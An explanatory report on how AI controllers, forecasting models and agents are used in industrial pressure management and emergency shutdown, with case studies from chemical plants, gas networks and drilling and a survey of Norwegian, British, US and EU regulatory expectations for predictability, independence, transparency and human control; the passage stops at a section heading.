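# Can AI decisions in pressure management and emergency response be predictable and transparent enough for safety regulators?

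## Pressure control, emergency shutdown and the kinds of AI involved

Pressure management keeps the pressure in a vessel, pipe, well or underground reservoir within safe limits. Oil and gas platforms, chemical plants, gas networks and carbon dioxide storage sites depend on it. Much of the work has been automatic for decades. Instruments measure the pressure, a computer adjusts valves, and a separate system shuts equipment down if the pressure climbs too far. Companies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems to forecast trouble, advise operators and, in some cases, move the valves. Before a company switches on such a system, a safety regulator needs to know what it could do, and afterwards the regulator needs to be able to find out what it did. How hard this is depends on the kind of AI and where in the plant it is used.

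### Why excess pressure is dangerous

A fluid under pressure stores energy, and if a wall or weld fails, that energy is released almost at once. If the fluid is flammable, a fire or explosion can follow. *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), a case study by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes how quickly this can happen. In June 2013, a heat exchanger at a Louisiana chemical plant stood idle, full of liquid propane, with the valves on its propane pipes closed. A supervisor investigating a drop in water flow elsewhere probably opened the valves that fed it hot water. The propane warmed and expanded but could not escape. About three minutes later the shell burst, at a pressure estimated from metal tests at between 46 and 84 bar. Two workers died and 167 people reported injuries.

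The exchanger had a relief valve, but one of the closed valves blocked the path to it. The company had added those valves in 2001 so it could clean one exchanger while another ran, and nobody noticed that they could isolate an exchanger from its relief valve.

### One vessel and its layers of protection

Plants use several safeguards, called layers of protection, because any single one can fail. According to Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, a safeguard counts as a layer only if it shares no common cause of failure with the other layers, does its job dependably, and is designed so that people can check it regularly.

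An example vessel that separates gas from liquid shows how the layers work. It normally runs at 80 bar, about 80 times atmospheric pressure. An alarm sounds at 90 bar, an automatic shutdown acts at 100 and a relief valve opens at 110. The pressures are made up, but the layout follows a worked example in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter by Lundteigen (2026) from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. In this scenario, the valve on the gas outlet sticks shut while gas keeps flowing in, and the pressure starts to rise by, say, 2 bar a minute.

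The process control system, which runs the plant in ordinary operation, reacts first. It detects the rise in pressure and commands the outlet valve to open wider, but the valve does not move. The system may have another option, such as reducing the inflow, but Lundteigen's method gives it no credit as a safeguard in this case because the trouble began with one of its own valves.

After five minutes the pressure reaches 90 bar and the alarm sounds. The operator then has another five minutes to work out what is wrong and cut the inflow, open another route for the gas, or send a colleague to turn a valve by hand. Lundteigen (2026) points out in *Safety Instrumented Systems* that operators often get their information from the process control system and act through it, so a fault there can disable both layers.

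The safety instrumented system has its own pressure sensor, its own logic and its own means of closing a valve on the inlet. Its logic is a single rule, which is to close the inlet if the pressure exceeds 100 bar. To do this, the system cuts the power to a small pilot valve, and a spring then shuts the inlet valve. A power failure has the same effect. Engineers call this design fail-safe, but it also means that a power failure on a normal day stops production. Some chemical processes can't safely be stopped this way and have to keep running until a reaction is complete, because stopping early could make the reaction uncontrollable.

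If the inlet valve fails to close, the relief valve opens at 110 bar and sends gas to the flare, where it burns. The relief valve is mechanical and contains no software. Norwegian offshore rules require two independent levels of protection for process equipment. These are usually an automatic shutdown and a mechanical relief valve, because the same flaw is unlikely to disable both.

If the relief valve also fails, the vessel may leak, and the task changes from preventing an accident to limiting one. Gas detectors trigger an emergency shutdown, which isolates sections of the plant and cuts electrical power that could ignite the gas. Firefighting, evacuation and rescue follow. Staff can also start the shutdown by push button, and Norwegian rules require a manual way to trigger it that works without the programmable parts of the system. Guidance from Norway's offshore safety regulator, called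 Ptil until 2024, adds that emergency shutdown must be in addition to the control system and the other safety systems. Faults in those systems must not impair it, and the same condition would also apply to an AI anywhere else in the plant.

### Wells, pipelines and reservoirs

The time available to respond varies widely between settings. During drilling, gas from the rock can enter the well and rise towards the surface, and the crew may have to close heavy valves at the top within seconds or minutes of noticing it.

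A gas network gives somewhat more time to respond, though not always enough. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), gives a timeline of the fires and explosions in Massachusetts in which one person died and 131 buildings were damaged. On 13 September 2018, pressure in a low-pressure network began to climb at 3:57 p.m. The first alarm reached a control room in Ohio at 4:04. The controller there could monitor the pressure but could not change it, and phoned a technician at 4:06. By 4:11 the first of three local fire departments had been called out. A technician isolated the faulty station at 4:30. Shutting down the rest of the network took until 7:24, partly because the manager in charge first had to ask the engineering department which valves to close. Much of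 emergency response involves finding and passing on information like this, which is one reason people look to AI for help.

Pressure decisions in carbon dioxide storage are among the slower ones. Operators inject the gas into deep rock for decades, and the pressure spreads far beyond the well. Too much pressure can crack the rock or make faults slip. *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited* (Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) cites the In Salah project in Algeria, where analysis of reservoir, seismic and rock-mechanics data led to the suspension of injection in June 2011. A decision like that can take weeks or months of study.

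The timescale changes what a regulator can ask for. When an AI must act within seconds, nobody can review its output before it takes effect, so the regulator needs assurance beforehand. Reservoir decisions leave plenty of time for review, but evidence about whether the model was right arrives slowly and, as Menke and colleagues note, is mixed with the effects of other causes.

### Four kinds of AI

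"AI" covers very different systems in a plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in six other countries, defines AI broadly enough to include conventional control logic and some safety instrumented systems. The vessel's 100-bar rule counts as AI by that definition, but most of the regulatory difficulty lies with systems whose behaviour comes from training.

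| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Same input, same output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A few sensor readings | A set action, such as closing a valve | Yes |
| Predictive model | Current and past readings | A forecast, a probability or a warning | Normally, until someone retrains it |
| Learned controller | Current readings, often with recent history | A setting for a valve, pump or compressor | Normally, while its parameters stay fixed |
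| Language-model agent | Instructions, documents and plant data | Text, and actions taken through other software | Often not |

An engineer writes a fixed rule down, and a second engineer can check it line by line. For a predictive model, developers instead collect data, choose a training method and let the method adjust the model's internal numbers until the forecasts fit. For the example vessel, such a model might take the last hour of pressures and flows and estimate the chance of reaching 90 bar within ten minutes. A learned controller is built similarly, often by trial and error in a simulator, but its output is a command to the outlet valve. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes the problem shared by both as indirect specification, meaning that the requirements reach the finished model only through data and training, so there is no written logic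 to compare with them.

An AI agent built on a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text) can give different answers to the same question because, as CISA explains, developers usually build randomness into these models. It can also produce plausible but false statements. The agencies conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

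Switching off the randomness would make the system repeatable, so it would always give the same answer to the same input, but nobody could tell from that how it will respond to a new input. A fixed neural network (a model made of many layers of simple calculations) can give the same wrong command every time the pressure is 87.3 bar at a particular flow and temperature, and its developers may never have tested that combination. With the 100-bar rule, anyone who reads the rule can tell what it will do for every possible pressure reading.

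### Advising, controlling and protecting

The same model can be a minor or serious concern depending on what its output is connected to, so three uses need separate treatment.

When an AI advises, a person decides whether to act on its output. On the example vessel, it might warn that the pressure is heading for 90 bar and suggest that the operator cut the inflow. All the automatic layers stay the same. The operator may follow bad advice, or may come to rely on the AI's warnings and fail to act when it misses a problem.

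In ordinary control, the AI moves the outlet valve directly to hold the pressure at 80 bar. CISA urges caution here because a problem can grow before the operators notice it. A bad command can raise the pressure, but the shutdown still trips at 100 bar and the relief valve still opens at 110 bar. Operators can rely on both protections only while the AI cannot change the shutdown's settings, block its valve or corrupt its sensor.

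An AI inside the safety function would itself determine whether the inlet valve closes. If it missed a single closure, most of the protection would be lost, leaving only the relief valve and the emergency response. False alarms matter too, since each one stops the plant. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to be used this way only in rare cases.

These uses are easy to confuse with levels of autonomy. Myklebust and colleagues borrow a scale from European aviation that runs from AI assisting a human, through the two working together, to AI operating alone. The scale measures how much the human does, but it doesn't show which protection layers remain if the AI is wrong, which is usually more important for a pressure vessel. An autonomous controller backed by an intact shutdown system may well be less dangerous than an AI assistant whose advice a hurried operator always accepts in an emergency.

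### Predictability and transparency

Predictability here means how well people can bound a system's behaviour, including its failures, before they use it. It does not require a forecast of every valve movement. For the example vessel, a proof that the pressure cannot exceed 110 bar would be more useful than an accurate estimate of the pressure at a given time.

For a model that outputs probabilities, the bound is statistical. Menke and colleagues give the example of a model whose ranges are meant to contain the true pressure 90% of the time but do so only 60% of the time. Such a model is overconfident, and its users should correct it before relying on it near a pressure limit. Good performance figures also hold only within the model's validity domain, the range of conditions for which there is evidence that it works, so a model trained on one reservoir is not guaranteed to work on another.

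Transparency is the degree to which operators, investigators and regulators can find out what a system did, why, and how far to trust it. CISA uses the word only for openness about how a system as a whole was built and works, and calls the reasons behind a single decision "explainability"; the definition here covers both. An AI Standards Hub workshop held to inform international standards proposed that the information must be faithful as well as understandable. This addition is useful because a clear explanation can be wrong. An operator with minutes before a shutdown also needs different information from an investigator with months to study it. The published ISO standard, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), sorts the information by what different groups need.

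Engineers argued about transparency and predictability long before machine learning. Safety logic ran on electrical relays until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, and Lundteigen recalls that many specialists distrusted the new controllers. They found software less transparent than relay wiring because it was harder to read, and they feared it would be less predictable because faults could stay hidden until a particular operating condition triggered them.

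Even when a control rule is transparent, predicting its effects requires knowing how the system's sensors and connections are installed. The pressure regulators in the Merrimack Valley followed a simple rule: open when the pressure in the main falls and close when it rises. Each station had two regulators in series, so that the second could take over if the first failed. But at one station, the small pipes that carried the pressure signal to both regulators were still attached to an old iron main when a work crew disconnected it. The pressure in the old main fell, and both regulators opened fully, as designed. Gas at around 75 pounds per square inch flowed into pipes meant for about half a pound. NTSB blamed weak engineering management because the company had planned the replacement of the main without first moving the signal pipes. Anyone who knew the rule and where those pipes ran could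 have foreseen the result.

The opposite case is an opaque model with a tight limit on its output. Suppose a neural network adjusts the outlet valve on the example vessel, and nobody can explain why it sets the valve to 47% open rather than 52%. Conventional logic then passes on only commands between 40% and 60%. Myklebust and colleagues show limiting logic of this kind placed after a trained model. A regulator can know every command that can reach the valve without understanding the network. But the limit does not control the pressure. If the outlet sticks shut, no permitted command will help, and the vessel depends on its shutdown and relief valve as before. And if the network keeps the valve at 40% while the pressure rises all afternoon, an investigator cannot learn why from the limit.

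## Where AI already advises on or controls pressure

Learned controllers already operate valves in a few plants, although the best-documented one regulates liquid level rather than pressure. On drilling rigs, predictive models warn of gas entering the well, and one supplier has tested a system that closes the well automatically. AI-guided injection of carbon dioxide is mostly at the proposal stage. Many of the published results come from companies that sell or have bought the systems, so the source and baseline of each figure matter.

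### What companies report using

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has tried to find out what AI its industries use. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) lists 247 uses in 14 sectors. The examples came from HSE staff and from an anonymous online survey, which ran from August to November 2024 and reached people mainly through LinkedIn. The count excludes 47 entries, including duplicates, complaints about AI and wishes for future systems.

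The researchers sorted these with software that assigns each description to the category whose definition has the closest wording. It classified 84% of a sample of 100 descriptions correctly. Control of plant or equipment accounted for 21% of the uses and health and safety management for 26%, while a third matched no category well enough and went into "other". The control category includes driverless quarry vehicles and warehouse robots as well as process plant, where the examples include models that adjust limits on fill levels and monitor for overpressure. A quarter of all the uses involved generating health and safety documents, such as risk assessments, so AI can influence a plant's safety without being connected to its equipment.

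The 21% cannot be taken as the share of British plants that let AI control equipment, because the respondents selected themselves, HSE staff added cases they happened to know about, and the researchers had to rely on what people wrote. Some respondents did not know what type of AI they had. Chambers and colleagues suggest that companies may be buying products without understanding the technology inside. If so, an inspector on site would get few useful answers.

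### A learned controller at a Japanese chemical plant

The longest public record comes from a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column must stay at a steady level, and the company wants to heat it with waste heat from elsewhere in the plant, using as little steam as possible. The supply of waste heat varies, and rain or a cold night can upset the balance. Conventional automatic control had not managed this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account of a 2026 talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura. Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, sponsored the coverage.

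Yokogawa's controller learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward, a method known as reinforcement learning. Training on the real column would have been dangerous and slow, so the companies first built a simulator from the plant's design information (Yokogawa, 2022). In each training run, the controller receives simulated sensor readings and chooses valve settings, and the simulator calculates how the column responds. The training program scores the result and adjusts the controller to make high-scoring choices more likely. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa says there were about 30 learning trials.

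The controller's behaviour depends heavily on its reward. When Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, called reward design the key to reinforcement learning. For the example vessel, which should stay at 80 bar, a developer might deduct one point for every bar of deviation and further points for every valve movement, to limit wear. If the penalty for valve movement is too heavy, the controller can learn to leave the valve alone while the pressure drifts towards the 90-bar alarm. A reviewer would have to work this out from the weights in the reward or catch it in testing.

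After training, engineers ran the controller on past operating data, including data from times when something had gone wrong. This check was useful but limited, because old records can show what the controller would have commanded but not how the column would have reacted. The team then fed it live data, with the AI only advising. For six months operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the process control system. Sakura said the team went back to training if the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear.

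The companies let the AI set the valves directly only after that. Fixed rules limit its commands, the plant's alarms and automatic protections stay active, and operators can switch it off and return to conventional control.

ENEOS had asked for at least 30 days of unbroken AI control. The trial began on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, until a scheduled maintenance shutdown. No operator took over, and all the product met its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

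The controller has been in use for more than four years, and Sakura reports no problems caused by the model. Staff say it stays within 5% of the target level, and they would like to reduce that to 2%. The companies also report that maintaining the liquid level on this one column takes 40% less steam than it did under manual control, with the same cut in related carbon dioxide emissions. The saving applies only to that task.

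All these figures come from the supplier and its customer. Still, a company that keeps a controller running for four years presumably finds it useful, which is better evidence than a launch announcement. That evidence covers ordinary operation, in summer and winter and with varying raw material. Four uneventful years give little information about whether the controller would respond appropriately in a rare emergency.

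The accounts also leave some doubt about which model produced the record. In 2023 the companies said that the same model had stayed in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and cited this as a sign of robustness. In the later interview, plant staff said that a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the 35-day trial. Both statements could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. But a regulator relying on years of good service would need to know for how many of those years the current version has been running.

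Yokogawa has since changed how it builds the simulator. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describes a process that starts with two years of the customer's operating records. Software learns a simulator from the records, the controller trains on that simulator, and engineers install the trained controller on a separate computer linked to the process control system. This should take less engineering than modelling a plant from its design, but the simulator is then a learned model with its own validity domain. Two years of records from a well-run plant may contain no dangerous rise in pressure, in which case any training the controller received for one would depend on the simulator extrapolating beyond the records.

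### Gas processing and gas lift

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several controllers using the same algorithm jointly run the unit that removes acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. The unit washes the gas with a chemical called amine, then uses steam to clean the amine for reuse. Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied.

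The company reported 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity, steadier operation and fewer manual interventions. It called these initial results and said a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement doesn't give the trial's length or a baseline, so the percentages are hard to compare with those from Yokkaichi.

In Abu Dhabi, the national oil company ADNOC and the technology company AIQ use a system called RoboWell to adjust gas lift in real time. Gas lift means injecting gas into an oil well to lighten the fluid and help it rise. JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reports that RoboWell has cut gas use by about 30%, steadied production and reduced manual work. The magazine calls it an autonomous well control system, which could mislead because RoboWell tunes production, while drillers use "well control" to mean preventing blowouts.

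Reinforcement learning has also been tested on pressure control in simulation. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes an experiment in which the pressure of the ethylene entering a simulated chemical plant suddenly changed. The AI read seven sensor values and chose a new target for a conventional pressure controller, which still moved the valve.

### A simulator's promise tested on real equipment

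*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulator's forecast with measured performance for a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. None of the industrial announcements makes this comparison. The network has two gas engines that produce heat and electricity, a boiler and a heat store. Every three minutes, the learned controller read the storage temperatures, heat demand, energy prices and equipment status and decided what to run. If the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range, the factory's usual rule-based controller took over until the temperature returned to that range.

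The researchers had calibrated their simulator against the real network. Over two days, its total for electricity was off by 6% and its total for gas by 5%. They then compared the learned controller with the rule-based one, first in simulation and then on the equipment.

| Measure | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Factory, 3 days: rules | Factory, 3 days: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
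| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Engine running time per start (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Carbon dioxide (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller beat the rule-based one on cost, temperature, efficiency and carbon dioxide. On the real network it did better only on carbon dioxide, where the saving fell from 9% to a little over 1%. It ran stably throughout but behaved oddly, repeatedly switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never using the second engine.

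Lademann and colleagues trace part of this to the lack of forecasts among the inputs and part to how the reward treated the future. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that arrives *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99. At one step every three minutes, a day is 480 steps, and 0.99^480 is about 0.008. A saving made a day later would count for less than 1% of the same saving now, so training would barely reward the controller for storing heat for a better price the next day. The discount factor is chosen during training and does not appear in the controller's commands.

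Three days on one heating network are too few to show how well learned controllers work in general, and the two factory runs started from different conditions. Temperature also often changes more slowly than pressure. Still, the test gives regulators good reason to ask for plant data whenever a company offers simulator results. It may also help explain the success at Yokkaichi, where the AI replaced manual adjustments on a task that ordinary automation could not handle, while the Darmstadt controller had to beat rules that already worked. Sakura advises keeping conventional controllers where they do the job.

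### Drilling and automatic well control

Drillers balance the pressure of fluids in the rock with the weight of the mud in the well. In managed pressure drilling they also adjust a valve on the returning mud, which lets them change the pressure faster. JPT's *BP Optimizing on the Go Using Automated Drilling Through MPD* reports that BP combined this method with autonomous drilling in October 2025, on a well in 7,000 feet of water. BP describes full closed-loop automation as its eventual goal, so people still play a part.

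If the balance fails, gas or liquid enters the well, which drillers call a kick. BP uses algorithms to detect kicks early, and JPT puts their accuracy at about 90%. Murray Auchincloss, speaking as BP's chief executive, gave a figure of 98% at a conference covered by S&P Global. A regulator can't learn much from either figure without the rates of missed kicks and false alarms. If kicks occurred in 10 out of 1,000 hours of drilling, a detector that never gave a warning would miss every kick but still be 99% accurate, because it would be right in the other 990 hours.

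Sources disagree somewhat about how mature these tools are. JPT's *Smart Kick Detection* describes an operator that developed, deployed and field-tested a detection system as a first step towards automating the response. Oil & Gas Journal's *Kick-prediction framework predicts offshore loss of well control* calls recent monitoring technology unproven in the field and poorly suited to complicated situations or bad sensor data. A successful field test under good conditions would not show that a system can handle those problems.

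Safe Influx, a company in Aberdeen, has built a system that detects a kick and closes the well. Its first field trial took place on a land rig in October 2019 (Net Zero Technology Centre, *Safe Influx achieves a successful field trial of Automated Well Control technology*, 2019). The centre's predecessor helped to fund the work. *Engineering, simulator testing help to integrate automated well control* (Atchison and Dunphy, 2024) describes later tests on a rig in Texas. Atchison works for Safe Influx, and Dunphy works for the firm that built the control system.

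The system monitors data from the rig for signs of a kick. When it finds one, it stops drilling and positions the pipe so that the blowout preventer, the stack of heavy valves at the top of the well, can close around it properly. It then stops the pipe's rotation, shuts down the mud pumps and closes a valve chosen beforehand. The driller can interrupt the sequence with an emergency stop or switch the whole system off. In the tests, the crew simulated a kick by running a second pump, and the sequence worked as planned. Safe Influx, the vendor, claims its system shuts in a well up to five times faster than people do, according to JPT's *Weatherford and Safe Influx Combine Technologies* (2020).

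This system acts autonomously but follows fixed rules. Engineers programmed its response to each scenario in advance. It does not yet have a certified safety integrity level (SIL), a rating of how reliably a safety function works. The developers chose a safety-rated computer, but the rig equipment on either side of that computer was not certified.

Drilling Contractor describes an earlier system that detected kicks and controlled pressure automatically but left closing the well to the driller. Godhavn, one of its developers, argued that closing the well should not be fully automatic.

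### Proposals for carbon dioxide storage

Machine learning could help storage operators decide how fast to inject carbon dioxide. The US Department of Energy's *Reliable Carbon Transport and Storage* (2023) suggests using it to calculate fluid pressure and rock stress in near-real time from changes in the gas's underground spread. Operators would use the results to guide injection. The report also suggests models that recommend new operating settings or give early warning of leaks and earthquakes.

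These ideas came from a series of discussions, and the document reports no trial in which a model set an injection rate. One proposal was to forecast how an old oil field would perform as a storage site, but the document notes that no suitable model existed yet. It also recommends holding back enough data to check any new model. This is harder underground than in a chemical plant, because a storage operator may have only a few wells in which to measure pressure.

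### The industry's case for agents

Supporters of AI agents want to go further than these systems do. Inuwa, in *From Automation to Autonomy*, describes agents that would observe an oil and gas operation, make decisions and carry them out with little human involvement. For example, they could cut flaring by coordinating production with pipeline capacity, or continuously tune solvent flows and compressors in a carbon capture plant. The expected benefits are faster responses, steadier operation and lower emissions. Inuwa accepts that people would still need to supervise the agents and that regulators would need to be able to audit their decisions.

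The argument has some force, because people adjust plants only now and then, while software can do it every few minutes without fatigue and balance several goals at once. At Yokkaichi, the AI can work both valves together, which staff there say an operator could not do.

The measured evidence is weaker and varies by benefit. Safe Influx makes the most striking claim about speed, but its system follows programmed rules, so the claim doesn't support learned agents in particular. Yokogawa's customers report steadier operation, but in Darmstadt the learned controller let the temperature fall further below target than rule-based control did. Emissions savings range from 40% on the task at Yokkaichi to about 1% in Darmstadt. Inuwa's article contains mostly proposals and few measured results from working agents.

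The word "agent" also covers very different systems. Yokogawa uses it for the controllers at Fadhili in the usual reinforcement learning sense, meaning whatever chooses the actions. Those controllers handle one process unit through a fixed set of inputs and outputs, so even if they ran well for years, a regulator would learn very little from that about an agent built on a large language model.

### The final safety function

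None of the learned systems described here is documented as performing the final safety function. Existing protection remains in place around the AI at Yokkaichi and Fadhili. BP's algorithms detect kicks, and the system that closes the blowout preventer runs on programmed logic.

The Norwegian offshore regulator, now called Havtil, commissioned a review of AI in the industry from DNV, a company that certifies and advises on industrial safety. In the review, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) expect AI to spread first through documents, software code and advice, and later into control, including drilling and well control. They do not expect it in safety functions in the near future, because the standards for such software are strict and a company would have to prove a great deal to meet them. The requirements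 for ordinary control software are looser because a separate safety function is expected to step in if it fails.

Markussen and colleagues do see one possible use for AI. Some safety functions today start only when a person presses a button, and an AI might one day be added as a second way to start them. The person could still press the button if the AI missed the danger, but a false alarm from the AI could also trigger the function.

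## What laws and regulators ask for

Havtil in Norway and HSE in Britain apply their existing safety rules to AI. Norwegian offshore law, for example, has no special rule for a company that wants to add an AI trigger to a push-button shutdown. The European Union (EU) has a law on AI, the AI Act, but the parts that matter most for pressure control start to apply only in December 2027 and August 2028. CISA and its partner agencies have published non-binding advice.

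The demands in these texts concern predictability, the independence of protection layers from one another, transparency and human control.

### Which texts bind

Havtil wrote to offshore companies in 2025 because its published information about AI was not always reaching the right people. During audits, its staff often met decision makers who knew little about how the rules apply to AI. The letter gives Havtil's interpretation of what selected binding regulations could mean for an AI system. These regulations set out what a safety system has to achieve without specifying the technology, so they apply to systems that use neural networks even though they never mention them.

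Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 similarly sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. In a 2026 statement, HSE explains that a company must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, including cyberattacks, and reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable". This means adding precautions until the next one would take money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI. Until then, a company considering a learned controller must judge what is reasonably practicable with few benchmarks.

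CISA's guidance creates no obligations, and the agencies describe every action under it as voluntary. A US pipeline or offshore operator that followed all of it would still have to meet its existing duties, including the federal safety rules for its industry.

The AI Act binds companies directly in every member state. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026, changing a key definition and postponing several deadlines. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the amendment, give examples of what the Act's strictest duties would cover. Even the final guidelines will not be binding because, as the Commission acknowledges, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

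Nuclear regulators are still working out how to regulate AI. In September 2024 the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper on what to consider when developing AI systems. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultants' report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, looks at how nuclear regulation could safely allow AI. The report is advice to the regulator and sets no requirements for nuclear operators.

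### Predictability

Norwegian regulations call a protection layer a barrier. If AI is part of a barrier, Havtil applies the same requirements for reliability, availability, integrity and robustness as for any other barrier. On the example vessel, an AI that decided when to close the inlet would have to meet the same reliability requirement as the 100-bar rule it replaced. The letter contains no method for showing that a trained model meets these requirements.

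Havtil is more specific about testing. Test criteria must represent the conditions in which the company will use the AI and cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation, so four years of steady running at Yokkaichi would provide only part of the evidence Havtil expects. Companies should also test how well the people, the AI and the organisation work together. Once the system is in service, the company must monitor the model for failures and biases and keep its data up to date.

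The letter also invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of knowledge about a danger is a reason for caution. Havtil considers AI insufficiently documented and reliable in many cases, and notes that the industry knows little about how it might contribute to an accident. The letter doesn't set a ban or a numerical limit on this basis, but in practice the principle probably means that a company has to fill the gaps in its evidence before relying on an AI, and can't argue that nobody has shown the system to be dangerous. HSE's statement has no equivalent principle. In Britain, a company would consider a lack of knowledge in its risk assessment, where it could also consider the cost of further testing.

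Adelard is stricter about AI that keeps learning after installation. Because its behaviour can change at any time, the developer would have to show that every possible change is safe. Adelard thinks this is infeasible in most cases, so in its report it generally assumes that the model stops learning before deployment.

CISA recommends setting thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional control, for example when the AI's performance falls too low. It also tells companies to compare an AI's false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose the pressure in the example vessel heads for 90 bar ten times a year, and a model catches nine of those events but also raises one false alarm a day. Only 9 of its 374 warnings a year, about 2%, would be real. Operators would soon learn to ignore them, even though the model detects 90% of the real events.

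### Independence

Havtil says Norway's independence requirements for fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems still apply when a company builds AI into them. So an AI that runs the outlet valve on the example vessel could not also decide when to close the inlet.

The case is harder if a company installs two models on separate computers, one for control and one for shutdown. If both were trained on the same operating records, both could fail under a condition missing from those records. The letter doesn't cover this case.

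CISA supports separation for cybersecurity reasons. It prefers that the plant send data out to the AI and that the AI have no permanent route back in, so an attacker who took over the AI could not use it to change the 100-bar setting. This arrangement suits a model that only forecasts or advises. A learned controller has to send commands to the plant, so its owner needs some other assurance that those commands can reach only the outlet valve.

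### Transparency

Havtil says companies must obtain technical documentation for AI, whether they buy it or build it. The documentation can cover the data, training, testing and validation, and Havtil expects to see it during audits and investigations. Employees' representatives must also have the chance to take part when AI changes how people work.

For operators, the main requirement is that the display shows the limits and uncertainties of the AI's results correctly and clearly. On the example vessel, the display would need to show more than an instruction to cut the inflow. It might add that the model estimates a 70% chance of reaching 90 bar, and that its training data included no days this cold.

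Havtil expects explainability in the interface too, but the letter does not define how much explanation is enough. CISA considers it an open question whether current techniques for explaining AI decisions are adequate for industrial plants. A company using a large neural network could therefore find it hard to satisfy Havtil, unless the regulator accepts a clear statement of uncertainty instead of an explanation.

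Much of CISA's practical advice concerns suppliers. CISA says buyers should use their contracts to find out which AI functions a product contains and where the model runs, and should keep the power to switch those functions off. Suppliers should report any sign that the AI can give bad advice or take the wrong action. Such contracts would have helped the companies in the survey by Chambers and colleagues that did not know what type of AI they had. CISA also recommends logging the AI's decisions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its commands from those of a person or another machine.

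The European Union's amended AI Act makes some of this sharing compulsory. If a company turns an ordinary AI system into what the Act calls a high-risk one, the original supplier must provide documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and makers of general-purpose language models may well specify this.

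In its statement, HSE does not separately require transparency, but a company could hardly produce a convincing risk assessment without knowing how its controller can fail.

### Human control

Where AI is part of a system that matters for safety, Havtil expects users to be able to monitor and control it safely and effectively at all times. This requires enough competent staff, as well as training and drills with the AI. The interface must also help people act quickly when something goes wrong.

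CISA goes further and advises companies to limit AI's active control of a plant without a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in its decisions. A strict reading of this advice counts against the controller at Yokkaichi, which sets its valves without human approval. CISA also suggests using safety thresholds or separate sensor readings to bring in a person when needed, which would be easier to combine with continuous control.

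Human approval makes less sense for a safety function. The inlet valve on the example vessel closes automatically partly because the operator may be busy, absent or mistaken. An AI that needed approval at 100 bar would lose that advantage. People need to be able to start a shutdown themselves, but letting them veto an automatic one could make the vessel more dangerous.

CISA's warning that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions is only advice, but it is the firmest statement in these texts about any one kind of AI. It is also hard to apply, because in an emergency there can be little difference between supplying information and making a decision. If a language model had given the manager in the Merrimack Valley a list of valves to close, it would only have been supplying information, but with buildings on fire the manager would have had little time to check the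 list, so the model would in effect have made the decision. HSE plans to research a related problem, how people's performance in hazardous industries changes when they hand some of their thinking to a tool.

### When the EU AI Act covers pressure control

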